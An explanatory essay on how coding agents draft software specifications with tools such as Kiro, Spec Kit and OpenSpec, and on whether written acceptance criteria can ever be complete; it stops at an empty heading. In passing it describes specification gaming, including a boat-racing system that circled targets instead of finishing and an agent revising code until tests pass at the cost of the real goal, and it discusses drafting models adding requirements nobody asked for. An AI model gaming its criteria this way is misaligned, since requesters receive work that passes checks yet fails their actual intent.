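# AI-drafted specifications and the incompleteness of written criteria

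## How AI-drafted specifications are produced and used

In spec-driven development, an AI coding agent builds software from a specification written in advance. A coding agent is a language model that can write, run and correct code with little supervision. The specification, or spec, is a document that states what a piece of work must do and when it counts as correct. Its basic unit is the acceptance criterion, a single condition the finished work must meet to be accepted. In most current practice a model also writes the spec, which is then called an AI-drafted specification. A person types a short request, the model expands it into requirements, criteria and a plan, and the person approves or edits the text.

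Software engineers have recommended writing the spec first for five decades, but specs took a lot of effort to write, went stale as systems changed and were hard to match to the code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, attribute the practice's return to AI agents now reading the specs. Agents can work from ordinary language, so nobody has to write the spec in a formal notation, and drafting one in conversation with an agent takes minutes. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, similarly write that specs used to be reference material for human developers and are now operational inputs to agents that generate code.

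The usual alternative is "vibe coding", in which a developer states a goal in a chat and reacts to the code that comes back. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the September 2025 post that launched the Spec Kit toolkit, describes the typical result as code that looks right but doesn't quite work. The intent behind the code is also recorded only in the chat session, where colleagues and later agents can't read it.

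According to the incompleteness thesis, written criteria for open-ended work always leave out something the requester cares about. The dispute over this claim is older than coding agents, but it has reopened now that a model can write dozens of criteria in minutes. The additional criteria might weaken the claim, or they might only make an omission harder to spot in a longer document. Which of these happens depends partly on who writes each line and when a person gets the chance to notice that one is missing.

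### From a request to a program

Kiro, a coding environment from Amazon, follows the simplest sequence. The example in Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* starts with a three-sentence request for a login system. Users should be able to register with an email address and password, log in, reset a forgotten password and log out, and the system must prevent brute-force attacks and check email formats. Kiro turns such a request into a requirements file containing user stories (short statements of who wants what and why), acceptance criteria, and the handling of errors and unusual cases. Kiro's user reviews the file for completeness, adds missing scenarios and confirms it.

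Kiro then generates a design document, which covers the system's components, data models, technology choices and testing strategy. The user checks that the design is feasible. A third file divides the work into tasks and lists the dependencies between them, and the user can change priorities or mark some tasks as optional. The agent then carries out the tasks, one at a time or all together. In the standard flow, according to Kiro's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, the user approves each phase before the next begins. To change a requirement after the design exists, the user edits the requirements file and has Kiro update the later documents to match. Kiro's *Feature Specs* also describes a reverse order for projects with strict technical constraints, in which the design comes first and Kiro derives the requirements from it.

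In the requirements-first order, the first approval matters most because the later files derive from the requirements. A scenario missing from the requirements has no criterion from which a task or test could be derived. Kiro's instructions leave the user to add the missing scenario.

Kiro phrases its criteria in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Mavin and colleagues introduced in 2009. One criterion from the login example is "WHEN a user submits invalid email format THE SYSTEM SHALL display email validation error". The part after "when" is the condition, an event that the system can detect. The part after "shall" is the required response, something that an observer can check. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a post on how the company checks specs automatically, treats the whole sentence as a logical implication of the form

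condition ⇒ response.

A tester can turn that into a test almost mechanically: enter a malformed address, then look for the message. But an implication binds only when its condition holds, and it demands nothing beyond the stated response. A system that displayed the error and created the account anyway would satisfy this criterion. To rule that out, the spec needs another line. (EARS also has a separate "if … then" pattern for errors, and by the rule in Kiro's own post an invalid email address belongs there.)

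### Spec Kit and OpenSpec

GitHub's Spec Kit adds a similar sequence to coding agents that developers already use. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) describes it as little more than a small installer and a set of templates and scripts. The user types a "specify" command and describes what to build and why, without mentioning technology, and the agent expands this into a full spec. A "plan" command takes the technical choices, such as frameworks and databases, and a "tasks" command breaks the plan into pieces, which the user then asks the agent to implement. Another file, the "constitution", holds the team's non-negotiable principles for every change, such as its rules on testing. All of these documents are plain text files that the user can edit. The process has since grown, and GitHub now lists nine commands: constitution, specify, clarify, plan,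 checklist, tasks, analyze, implement and converge.

GitHub wrote in its launch post, "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." At each checkpoint, the developer is supposed to ask whether the spec captures what they want to build and whether the AI left anything out or missed any edge cases.

The third widely used tool, Fission-AI's *OpenSpec*, does the drafting in one step. To add a dark colour scheme, for example, a user types a "propose" command with the name of the change, and the agent writes a proposal, the requirements with their scenarios, a technical design and a task list. An "apply" command starts implementation. An "archive" command files the change away and updates the project's standing specs, of which there is one per capability. Fission-AI advertises OpenSpec's lack of "rigid phase gates" as an advantage over Spec Kit.

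The tools therefore differ most in where they require a person's approval. The approval column below is based on Agarwal and colleagues' reading of the tools' documentation.

| Tool | Documents the agent drafts | Where a person must act before building | Optional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, standard flow | Requirements, design, tasks | Approval between phases | Analysis of the requirements for conflicts and gaps |
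| Spec Kit | Spec, plan, tasks | The user starts each step, with no separate approval | Clarifying questions, quality checklists, comparison of the documents with one another |
| OpenSpec | Proposal, requirements, design, tasks | No approval required; the user starts the build | Comparison of the finished code with the change |

Even the strictest of these arrangements records only that a person let the process continue, not how carefully they read the document.

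### Questions and marks for undecided points

A short request leaves most decisions open. GitHub gives the example "add photo sharing to my app", which it says forces a model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. A tool can have the model guess, visibly mark the decision as open, or ask the user, and current tools mix all three.

The drafting instructions in GitHub's *Spec Kit* direct the agent to make informed guesses from context and industry standards. The agent may mark an undecided point "needs clarification", for example because it has a large effect on scope or no reasonable default, but a spec may contain no more than three of these markers. The "clarify" command, which GitHub recommends running before the plan, then asks the user at most five questions per session. These limits keep the exchange short but leave the agent to settle any remaining open points itself.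 The agent is instructed to record the reasonable defaults it chose in an "Assumptions" section of the spec, so a reader who wants to check its guesses can start there.

Kiro has a more elaborate optional check. As Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* described it in November 2026, the check takes minutes and searches the whole set of requirements for contradictions, vague terms such as "large files", undefined concepts and missing edge cases. It turns each finding into a question with suggested fixes, and the user can select a fix, type a different answer or dismiss the question.

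According to Kiro's post on requirements analysis, a language model first rewrites vague criteria into testable ones. It then translates each criterion into formal logic several times, and a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, groups the translations that behave identically on every possible input. If nearly all the translations agree, Kiro accepts the majority reading. If they fall into a few dominant groups, the wording is probably ambiguous, and Kiro prompts the user to choose the right reading. If no group dominates, the criterion needs rewording. A separate step searches the formal version for conflicting rules and situations that no rule covers.

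The post works through a feature for deleting a property from a rental platform. The draft had five criteria. One required the platform to remove the record, while another required it to keep the record for audit and hide it from users. The rewriting step resolved the contradiction, amended three criteria and added three more: a refusal when the property has active leases, an error when the property doesn't exist, and a return to the previous screen when the owner cancels. The last two are routine, but the lease rule is a business decision that the model supplied. Neither the original story nor its five criteria mentioned leases, though the rule may well be what the owner wants.

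Kiro's engineers acknowledge that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is an independent means of telling a correct result from an incorrect one. Comparing translations finds the points where the model's translations differ, so if they all share the same wrong reading, the comparison produces no question for the user. When it does produce questions, Kiro can also let a second model choose the answers instead of the user.

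Kiro's *Quick Spec* mode skips all the approvals. The user answers questions about scope, constraints and edge cases at the start, and Kiro then writes the requirements, design and tasks in a single pass. The company suggests the mode for familiar features and rapid prototypes, and recommends the standard flow for high-stakes systems and fields with heavy compliance duties. In Quick Spec, the user can skip reading the finished requirements and contributes only a request and some answers, so their input is limited to the topics covered by that request and the model's questions.

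### How long a specification stays in force

Tools also differ in what happens to the spec once the code exists. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried Kiro, Spec Kit and a third tool, Tessl, and distinguished three levels of the practice:

- **Spec-first:** someone writes a spec before the code and uses it for the task at hand.
- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the spec after the task and goes on using it to change and maintain the feature.
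- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the spec and never touch the code.

Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first. She classed Kiro and Spec Kit as spec-first and found only Tessl, then in private beta, aiming to go beyond that level. Some of Tessl's code files began with a comment telling people not to edit them. By 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues, Kiro prescribed one continuing spec per feature, OpenSpec kept both current specs and an archive of past changes, and Spec Kit left the choice to the team.

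The level determines where an omission can be discovered. A developer who notices a fault under a spec-first approach can repair the code and leave the document unchanged. Under spec-as-source, the repair has to be made in the document, so someone must first work out which line was missing.

### Who uses these tools, and who writes

Until 2026, most accounts of spec-driven development came from people who sell or promote it. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, did the first systematic study of it. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a spec-driven development tool, and analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which were relevant. They also searched GitHub, the largest public host of code, for files with the names that most of these tools use, and found 470,795 spec files in 73,030 repositories (a repository is a project's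 code together with its history). They searched for Kiro's files separately because Kiro uses different names.

Much of that corpus consists of homework, copied templates and abandoned experiments. One app-generating service accounts for 13,749 repositories, one per app. For closer analysis, the researchers kept only projects that used a recognisable tool and had an open-source licence, at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of interest) and at least ten recorded changes to their specs. That left 266 repositories, 13 of which used Kiro, with 36,890 files in total. OpenSpec produced 78% of the files, so findings from this sample describe its users better than users of other tools. The interviewees were volunteers and probably keener on the practice than most developers. The researchers did not measure how closely two people coding the same interview would agree.

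The growth figures are striking even allowing for how the corpus was assembled. Of the spec files, 99.7% first appeared in 2025 or later, and 92% in 2026. The researchers had excluded 6,705 files from before 2024 because they predate the practice, but adding them back lowers the first figure only to about 98%. Searching for the tools' own file names also favours recent work, since older specifications had other names or never reached a public repository. The figures therefore measure the spread of a particular kind of tool. One such tool, Spec Kit, had more than 96,000 stars on GitHub in 2026, by GitHub's own count.

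Many more projects try a tool than adopt it for regular use. Kiro's requirements files appeared in 12,497 repositories, of which 13 passed all the filters. The numbers were 10,619 and 71 for Spec Kit, and 8,926 and 165 for OpenSpec. Most projects were excluded for having too few stars, so these figures don't show how many stopped using the tools. Among the better-known projects, however, about three in ten had made at most one recorded change to their specs.

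Almost all of the 21 participants interviewed had agents draft their specs. The participants supplied the intent and reviewed the result, some in full and some in part. They wrote specs themselves mainly for the most uncertain work. For 12 participants, the material for the specs came at least partly from conversation or research with the agent. Six started from documents that others in their organisation had written, such as product requirements, and five had the agent reconstruct a spec from existing code.

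Few participants used the method for everything. They tended to skip it for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts, and an estimated 82% of the specs in the sample describe new features. Böckeler's experience suggests why. When she asked Kiro to fix one small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Almost all participants added their own steps and conventions to a published tool or built their own tools.

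Participants differed most in when they checked the agent's work. Seven approved each phase of each change, sometimes after only skimming it. Three specified the whole system before any code was written, in some cases over months. The largest group, ten people, approved the spec and then let agents build from it with little supervision, relying on tests, automated checks and other agents to catch mistakes.

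## Why written criteria are said to be incomplete

A developer who approves a spec and leaves an agent to build from it relies on the written criteria to separate good results from bad ones. According to the incompleteness thesis, criteria for open-ended work can never do this perfectly.

A task is open-ended when many different results would be acceptable and no short rule identifies them. Sorting a list of numbers is not open-ended, because an output is right exactly when it contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software stays hard to build, Brooks (1986) named sorting as one of the exceptional fields where a statement of the problem was enough to generate a program, because a few parameters describe it completely. He could not see how the technique would extend to ordinary software.

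### Two sets of results

Let A be the set of results that the requester would accept after seeing them and understanding how they behave. Let C be the set of results that pass every written criterion. The specification gap is the difference between these sets, and it has two parts:

- false acceptances, which are in C but not in A: they pass, and the requester would refuse them;
- false rejections, which are in A but not in C: they fail some criterion, and the requester would have been happy with them.

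Even a one-line agreement can lack both a condition and an exception that it needs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares instructions for AI systems with contracts between people, gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Rotten peas would satisfy the wording, although the buyer would not want to pay for them. A farmer who lost the whole crop to a hurricane would break the agreement, although neither side meant to demand delivery in that case.

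According to the incompleteness thesis, C and A never coincide for open-ended work, because the criteria always leave out some condition or exception that the requester cares about.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that write tests and answer keys, uses the same two sets and measures their overlap in two ways. Precision is the share of C that lies in A, and recall is the share of A that lies in C. The paper's use of "omission" can mislead, because there it means an acceptable result that a test or key leaves out. In a specification, an omission is a missing line, and most missing lines have the opposite effect, since they let an unacceptable result through.

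### An example with numbers

Suppose that an online shop wants customers to be able to export their order history. Take 100 candidate implementations. The shop would accept 20 of them, 35 pass the written criteria, and 18 do both. (The figures are made up, and in practice nobody has such a list.)

| | Shop would accept | Shop would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the criteria | 18 | 17 | 35 |
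| Fails the criteria | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 35 implementations that pass, the shop would refuse 17, a false acceptance rate of about 49%. Of the 20 that the shop would accept, the criteria exclude 2, a false rejection rate of 10%. The criteria match the shop's judgment on 81 of the 100 candidates, but that figure is inflated by 63 failures that the shop would never be offered.

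Suppose nine of the 17 false acceptances share a fault that lets customers download somebody else's orders by changing the customer number in the web address. No line of the spec forbids this. The missing criterion is "WHEN a customer requests an export THE SYSTEM SHALL include only orders that this customer placed". With that line added, 26 implementations pass and the shop would refuse eight of them, so the false acceptance rate drops to 8/26, or about 31%. A reader could have confirmed that every line of the original spec was correct without finding the fault.

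The two false rejections come from a line in the spec that requires the download to start within two seconds. The two rejected implementations prepare the file in the background and email a link, which would suit the shop well. If the drafting model added the time limit without being asked, the limit is an invented requirement.

A result has to pass every criterion, so an extra criterion can shrink C but never enlarge it. With each new criterion, the number of false acceptances therefore falls or stays the same, and the number of false rejections rises or stays the same. The false acceptance *rate* can move either way, depending on which results the new criterion excludes. A needless criterion that excluded six of the 18 good implementations that pass, and none of the 17 bad ones, would raise the false acceptance rate from 49% (17 of 35) to 59% (17 of 29) and the false rejection rate from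 10% to 40%.

### Where the grounds come from

Written criteria are said to be incomplete for five reasons: writing everything down takes time and effort, nobody foresees every situation, the requester has not made some of the decisions, nobody can check some qualities from a written criterion, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding precision.

Economists worked out three of these grounds in studying contracts, which resemble specs in that one party writes down in advance what another must do. Tirole's survey *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) listed unforeseen contingencies, the cost of writing contracts and the cost of enforcing them as the standard explanations, and added that most economists saw something in them but few were comfortable with them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the list to AI, with the contract replaced by a reward function, the formula that scores each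 outcome for a system in training. The ground about undecided wants comes mainly from software engineering, and the one about stopping from the theory of planning.

### The cost of writing everything down

Even parties who could foresee every contingency might find that there are too many to be worth describing. The shop may know about part refunds, split deliveries, orders in other currencies and accounts that it merged years ago. It may still choose to leave them out of the spec, which can be sensible if describing them would take a day and correcting an occasional odd file would take less work.

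Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield divide the effort into discovering contingencies, evaluating them and drafting terms for them. Only the last is writing, so someone who is given the wording still has to find out that merged accounts exist and decide what their owners should see.

The number of contingencies is also a poor guide to the cost of writing them down. Tirole reports that models with a fixed cost per contingency drew criticism as arbitrary, partly because they would make a clause that ties wages to prices infinitely expensive. Prices can take infinitely many values, but the clause is one sentence. Similarly, "only orders that this customer placed" covers every customer the shop will ever have. Situations that share a rule take little writing to cover, but each exception needs its own line. Tirole concluded that economics had no good model of writing costs and that case studies would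 be very useful.

Coding agents challenge this reason more obviously than the others. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the effort barrier that kept most projects from writing specs first "may no longer apply", but their study did not measure effort.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

People can't write criteria for situations they haven't thought of. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points scored along the course. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the designers did not anticipate that the system would score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. This is a well-known case of specification gaming, which means meeting the written criteria in a way that defeats their purpose. Unanticipated situations also arise in ordinary software. For example, if a gift message in the shop's export begins with an equals sign, spreadsheet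 software may treat it as a formula and run it.

The main objection to this ground comes from economic theory. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that a contract need not be any worse because the parties cannot describe or even foresee future situations, if they can estimate the probabilities of their own future payoffs. Tirole's survey gives the example of a company that hires a laboratory to invent something. Nobody can describe the invention beforehand, so the contract only requires the laboratory to present a technique when it has one, and the company to either take it at an agreed price or refuse it and pay nothing. If the price is 70, the company accepts an invention worth 100 to it and refuses a worthless one.

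The scheme weakens if the two sides can renegotiate. The company can reject a useful invention, pretend it is worthless, and then settle for an even split at a price of 50. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to explain contractual incompleteness rigorously. Tirole acknowledged that the original result might be more informative about the difficulty of modelling than about real contracts.

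The objection is useful for specs mainly because it explains how the company manages without a description. The company inspects the result and recognises what it is worth. Written criteria are still incomplete, but the gaps do less harm when the requester can judge the finished work. The shop's manager would notice a garbled file at once, but opening one export would not reveal that strangers can download it too. A requester who lets automated tests replace the inspection loses this protection entirely.

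### Decisions that the requester has not made

Both grounds so far assume that A exists and is hard to describe. Brooks disputed that assumption, writing that "the client does not know what he wants". According to Brooks, clients usually don't know which questions they need to answer and have almost never thought about the problem in the necessary detail. Brooks also claimed that no client, even with an engineer's help, can specify a modern software product completely, precisely and correctly before somebody has built and tried some versions of it. Brooks based this on experience and gave no measurements. The essay recommends building quick prototypes and letting the client react to them.

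If the shop has never considered whether an export should include cancelled orders, it has no preference yet, and part of A is undefined. A spec that doesn't address the question therefore isn't omitting a known preference.

Building can also change what a client wants, even when the client had already decided. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) gave two reasons why specification and implementation must overlap, in answer to colleagues who held that the spec should be finished first. First, the available technology may force a change to the spec. A programmer who builds a stack (a store from which a program always removes the newest item first) as an array (a block of memory of fixed size) may have to limit how many items it can hold. Second, an implementation choice may suggest something worth adding. A programmer who builds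 an editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine may get wild-card searches with little extra work, and the spec may then grow to include them. The shop could face both if a reporting component it already owns caps every file at 10,000 rows and also offers filtering by date.

Sometimes people postpone decisions on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect several reasons why contracts are incomplete, including planned renegotiation, in which the parties sign an incomplete contract because they expect to know more later. Completeness isn't always desirable, because filling every gap on the first day would mean deciding with worse information.

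### Qualities that nobody can check from the text

A contract term is of little use if a court can't verify whether someone has met it. Tirole's example is the lecture on which the survey is based. When he agreed to give it, there was no precise definition of a proper lecture on the subject, only a "vague and rather unenforceable intent" to suit a general audience and offer insights for future research. Anyone can write that intent down as a criterion, but two honest readers could still disagree about whether a given lecture meets it.

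The shop may likewise want its export to be easy to understand. The person or model drafting the spec can leave this out, include it without defining what that means, or replace it with something measurable, such as a limit of 12 columns with a heading on each. A file with 12 cryptic headings would meet that requirement but still be hard to understand.

Using a measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who considered whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such a bonus shifts effort toward test scores and away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may lead to better teaching. Similarly, paying mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to report faults that aren't there. The best contract therefore sometimes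 leaves out a condition that would have been easy to include.

It is unclear how far this applies to coding agents. Teachers and mechanics have their own interests, whereas an AI system is in principle supposed to share its designer's goal. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that conflict still arises whenever the stated objective differs from the intended one, because the system then achieves the stated objective at the expense of the intended one. An agent that keeps revising its code until a set of tests passes is in a similar position.

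What people can check can also change. For AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate an unverifiable term with a learning problem that no known technique can solve. New techniques can therefore reduce the number of unverifiable terms, but adding more text can't.

### No natural place to stop

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that problems of social policy have no definitive formulation. They called such problems "wicked" and listed the lack of a stopping rule among their properties. Unlike a chess player, who knows when the game is over, a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, and could always have continued.

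A version of this appears in an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from research on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase stands in its path. The obvious repair is a rule against disturbing things. But perhaps the robot has a deadline that it can't meet without knocking the vase over. Perhaps the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase, or perhaps those same patients hold the vase sacred. Each refinement raises a question that didn't exist before it. The shop's rule about a customer's own orders does the same thing once someone asks about a couple who share an account, or the executor of a customer who has died. (Programmers know a blunter form of the argument from Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026): enough precision turns the spec into the program.)

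Rittel and Webber were writing about planning in a society whose members disagree about what is good. An order export is a much tamer problem, and their argument applies to software mostly where several people count as the requester. For example, the shop's privacy officer might want delivery addresses left out of the file, while its customer service team wants them in. No single set A exists until someone decides whose acceptance counts. For a single requester with modest needs, the endless questions may well concern rarer and rarer cases, and then the lack of a stopping rule does little harm.

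### A weak thesis and a strong one

The five grounds can support two different conclusions. The weak thesis is that written criteria always leave something out. The strong thesis is that nobody can write criteria complete enough for the requester to rely on them alone.

Suppose the shop keeps adding well-chosen lines until only 19 implementations pass, 18 of them acceptable. The false acceptance rate is now 1/19, or about 5%. The weak thesis is still true, but the truth of the strong one depends on what the last bad implementation does. If it puts the columns in an odd order, the criteria are complete enough for any practical purpose, but if it leaks customers' addresses, a 5% rate is far too high.

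The older authors don't all make the same claim. Brooks holds something close to the strong thesis, but only for specs written before anyone has tried a version of the product. Rittel and Webber hold it for social policy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call human contracts "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", and misspecified rewards "largely unavoidable", but they also observe that people rely on incomplete contracts all the time. A worker paid for each box moved will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because law, custom and the prospect of being fired supply the missing term.

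For the same reason, the error rates in the shop example describe the criteria but don't measure how an agent chooses among the results that pass. An agent that picked at random would deliver something unacceptable 49% of the time. One that knows how online shops normally work might almost never do so, while one that searched for the easiest way to pass could do so more often than the agent picking at random.

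The weak thesis is hard to test with evidence, because a determined critic can always think of one more case. Experience could contradict the strong thesis, which is also the version that would give a team reason to distrust an approved spec.

### What cheaper writing could change

Brooks's diagnosis suggests a pessimistic answer: the hard part of building software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". The arithmetic is simple. If writing takes up a share *w* of the effort of specifying something, then making it free divides the total effort by no more than

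1 / (1 − *w*).

If writing takes half the effort, eliminating that effort makes the work twice as fast. For a tenfold gain, writing would have to take nine-tenths of the effort. Brooks applied the same reasoning to software work as a whole and expected only marginal gains from anything that just made expression easier.

But a model that drafts acceptance criteria also proposes content, as Kiro did with the rule about active leases. The reasons given for incompleteness therefore differ in whether the missing content exists anywhere for a model to supply. It exists if it is a condition the shop knows but never wrote down, or a pitfall many other shops have already met, but not if it is a decision nobody has made. Adding sentences doesn't remove the difficulty when the content exists but no test can settle it, or when each answer raises another question.

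That gives five hypotheses, each of which evidence could overturn.

| Ground | Could cheaper writing reduce the gap? | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | Yes, for conditions that the requester or the model already knows | AI-drafted specs lack routine conditions as often as short handwritten ones |
| Unforeseen situations | Partly: situations common to many projects, but not facts peculiar to one requester | Drafts miss common situations as often as local ones |
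| Undecided wants | No, except where a draft prompts the requester to decide early | Teams with fuller specs change far fewer requirements after trying a first version |
| Uncheckable qualities | No, and measurable substitutes may do harm | Longer lists of criteria reliably improve qualities that no criterion measures |
| No stopping point | No: the list gets longer, but someone must still choose where it ends | Independent reviewers of a long draft run out of relevant conditions to add |

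## The argument that cheap drafting removes the incompleteness

People who build and promote spec-driven tools have between them supplied an argument against the incompleteness thesis. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Written criteria were thin mainly because they were expensive to write.
2. A model can write them in minutes.
3. Models know the common edge cases that a requester forgets.
4. Repeated checking finds most of what the first draft missed.
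5. The gap that remains is small enough to ignore.

If all five hold, every spec may still lack something, but teams would have no reason to worry about it. The strong thesis, that nobody can write criteria complete enough to rely on alone, would then be false.

Mintlify's *Spec Driven Development*, a copy of the text that explains Spec Kit's method, states the argument most boldly. According to this text, earlier remedies such as better documentation and stricter processes failed because they accepted a gap between specification and implementation as inevitable, and once specs generate the code, "there is no gap—only transformation". This claim concerns the gap between the spec and the program. An agent that follows every line of the spec exactly still does nothing to close the specification gap, which is the difference between what the spec accepts and what the requester would accept. Such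 an agent may even make an omission more harmful, because there is no longer a programmer who might ask about the missing line while writing the code.

GitHub makes a weaker claim in its launch post. It warns that developers often discover a model's wrong assumptions only when they are deep into the implementation, and it offers a clear spec as the remedy. The agent that drafts the spec has to make many of the same assumptions, only earlier, so the benefit is that a person can read and correct them. Marc Brooker of Amazon, in a post for Kiro, also defends specs as documents that people keep revising.

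### What writing used to cost

There is some support for the idea that criteria were thin because writing them took effort. Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models*, describe acceptance tests as work that teams often find tedious and give low priority, at the risk of missing edge cases. GitHub says that in larger organisations many security, compliance and design requirements already exist, but in somebody's head, in a wiki that nobody reads or across old Slack conversations. GEICO, an American insurer, says in *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* that the concept isn't novel and attributes the new tools to economics.

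Automated drafting can save a lot of time. *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (Fonseca, Lima and Faria, 2025) describes a tool built for BMW's customer app that turns a work ticket and the related code changes into test scenarios and runnable tests. On 13 real tickets, the tool took less than five minutes per feature. All the practitioners surveyed reported saving time, often a full developer-day per feature.

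But the tickets already contained acceptance criteria, and developers had already changed the code. The BMW tool therefore mostly saved drafting effort rather than discovery effort, in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms. Tool makers' own figures are weaker evidence. DinCoder's *Why Spec-Driven Development?* compares 15 minutes with its tool to "12+ hours" of writing documents by hand, but this is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the manual tasks it lists add up to between 9.5 and 12.5 hours.

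Planning still adds cost and time even when drafting is cheap. Agarwal and colleagues quote a team whose spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long.

Now that AI makes drafting easy, a team no longer has much excuse for leaving out a condition it knows about. It is much less certain that the effort of drafting was the main reason for thin criteria. An online shop that never thought about its merged accounts would have left them out of its export spec however easy the spec was to write.

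### Edge cases that others have already met

A model trained on a great deal of writing about software can propose conditions as well as write them down. In *Introducing Kiro*, Amazon's July 2025 announcement of the tool, Swaminathan and Singh give the example of the request "Add a review system for products". Kiro expands it into user stories for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews, with criteria for the "edge cases developers typically handle". Swaminathan and Singh say this makes the assumptions behind the prompt explicit, so that users know Kiro is building what they want.

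Ferreira and colleagues tested something similar at an automotive software company. Their tool, which used the now dated GPT-4 Turbo, generated acceptance scenarios from the title and description of a user story. Employees used it 166 times in two months. They answered a feedback question after 65 of those uses and called the result useful in 62 cases. One user wrote that the tool had generated an error scenario the team had not considered, and the team then added an error screen to the product.

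That is a real omission, found before it showed up in use. The 95% approval rate is harder to interpret because about three-fifths of the uses produced no answer, and a person can find a set of scenarios useful without knowing what it lacks.

Models can also infer some needs particular to one organisation, if they have the right material. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), a model read interview transcripts from the security company eSentire and proposed requirements that nobody had stated. Domain experts thought that 75% of these requirements could save time, but they were mainly useful for starting further conversations with the people interviewed, not as features ready to build. The study was preliminary and covered only one company.

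Experiments by a supporter of writing specs first show the limits more clearly. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted one bug in each of five short functions and had Anthropic's model Claude review them without a spec. In every run, Claude found all the textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in dividing a list into pages. Zietsman then planted violations of rules specific to a particular trade. One function interpolated interest rates linearly, although the convention in bond markets is log-linear. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern but declared the function correct.

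A third experiment used four models from three families as reviewers. None of them flagged a function that allowed the code for an injury's external cause as the principal diagnosis, which the medical coding rules forbid. Another function swapped the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini detected this error every time, but Claude's reviews gave the swapped values as the official rule in all five runs.

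Zietsman designed these bugs to test a hypothesis and used only five per experiment. Later models may know the conventions that these models missed. The models were also reviewing code, not drafting specifications. Still, a model that doesn't know a rule can hardly propose it as a criterion. A better model could learn any published rule, but not a policy that a company has never published.

Somebody can tell the model about the policy. Zietsman did this by accident in a first run of the second experiment, where the descriptions inside the functions stated the conventions. This gave the reviewer something to compare the code with, so Zietsman had to remove the descriptions and start again. The model can apply a local rule once a person has written it down, but somebody first has to realise that it needs writing down.

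### Checking the draft again and again

GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* lists "multi-step refinement" as one of the practice's principles. Proponents hope that many imperfect checks will together make a good one.

Simple arithmetic shows when they would. Suppose a draft has *N* omissions. The checker can't detect a share *s* of them from the material it has, and each pass finds any one of the rest with probability *p*. If the passes are independent and the corrections introduce no new faults, the expected number left after *k* passes is

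*N* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)^*k*].

If a specification has 100 omissions, ten of them undetectable, and a checker has a 30% chance of finding each of the other 90 on each pass, then after 14 passes fewer than one detectable omission will remain on average, along with all ten undetectable ones. Most further passes would find nothing, which is good evidence that few detectable omissions are left but no evidence about the undetectable ones.

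Actual checkers may not perform so well. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied records of nine pieces of work they had done with a workflow they designed, in which a separate AI reviewer checks each document against a fixed list of defects. The reviewer's instructions describe "no defect found" as the answer to expect most of the time. In 37 reviews of four specs, the reviewer never gave that answer. It reported 35 blocking defects, 60 serious ones and 90 lesser observations.

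Across all document types in three of the projects, 30 repeat reviews followed a report of no blocking defects, and six of them reported a blocking defect. The documents had changed between reviews, so some of these defects may have been new. Abdo and Brom also had no independent list of true defects, so they can't tell how many findings were real or how many defects the reviewer missed. A reviewer's findings are a poor guide to when to stop if it always finds something, or if it finds nothing because it doesn't check thoroughly enough.

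One item on their list does address omissions. It is to check whether the spec covers every decision in an earlier record, which the agent compiles by interviewing the user. Eight of the blocking findings cited this item. However, a topic that never came up in the interview is missing from both documents, so comparing them can't reveal it.

*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models as judges of requirements. The model it tested was highly unreliable at finding completeness defects, almost always missed incorrect requirements, and never detected an unnecessary one. Such a checker would leave invented requirements in place however many times it ran.

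Kiro extracts general properties from the spec, such as "any authenticated user can view any active listing", and tests the program on many inputs to see whether they hold. This can reveal mistakes that a few hand-picked examples would miss. But it only checks the code against the spec, so it can't reveal a rule that the spec is missing.

### A refactoring with no human code review

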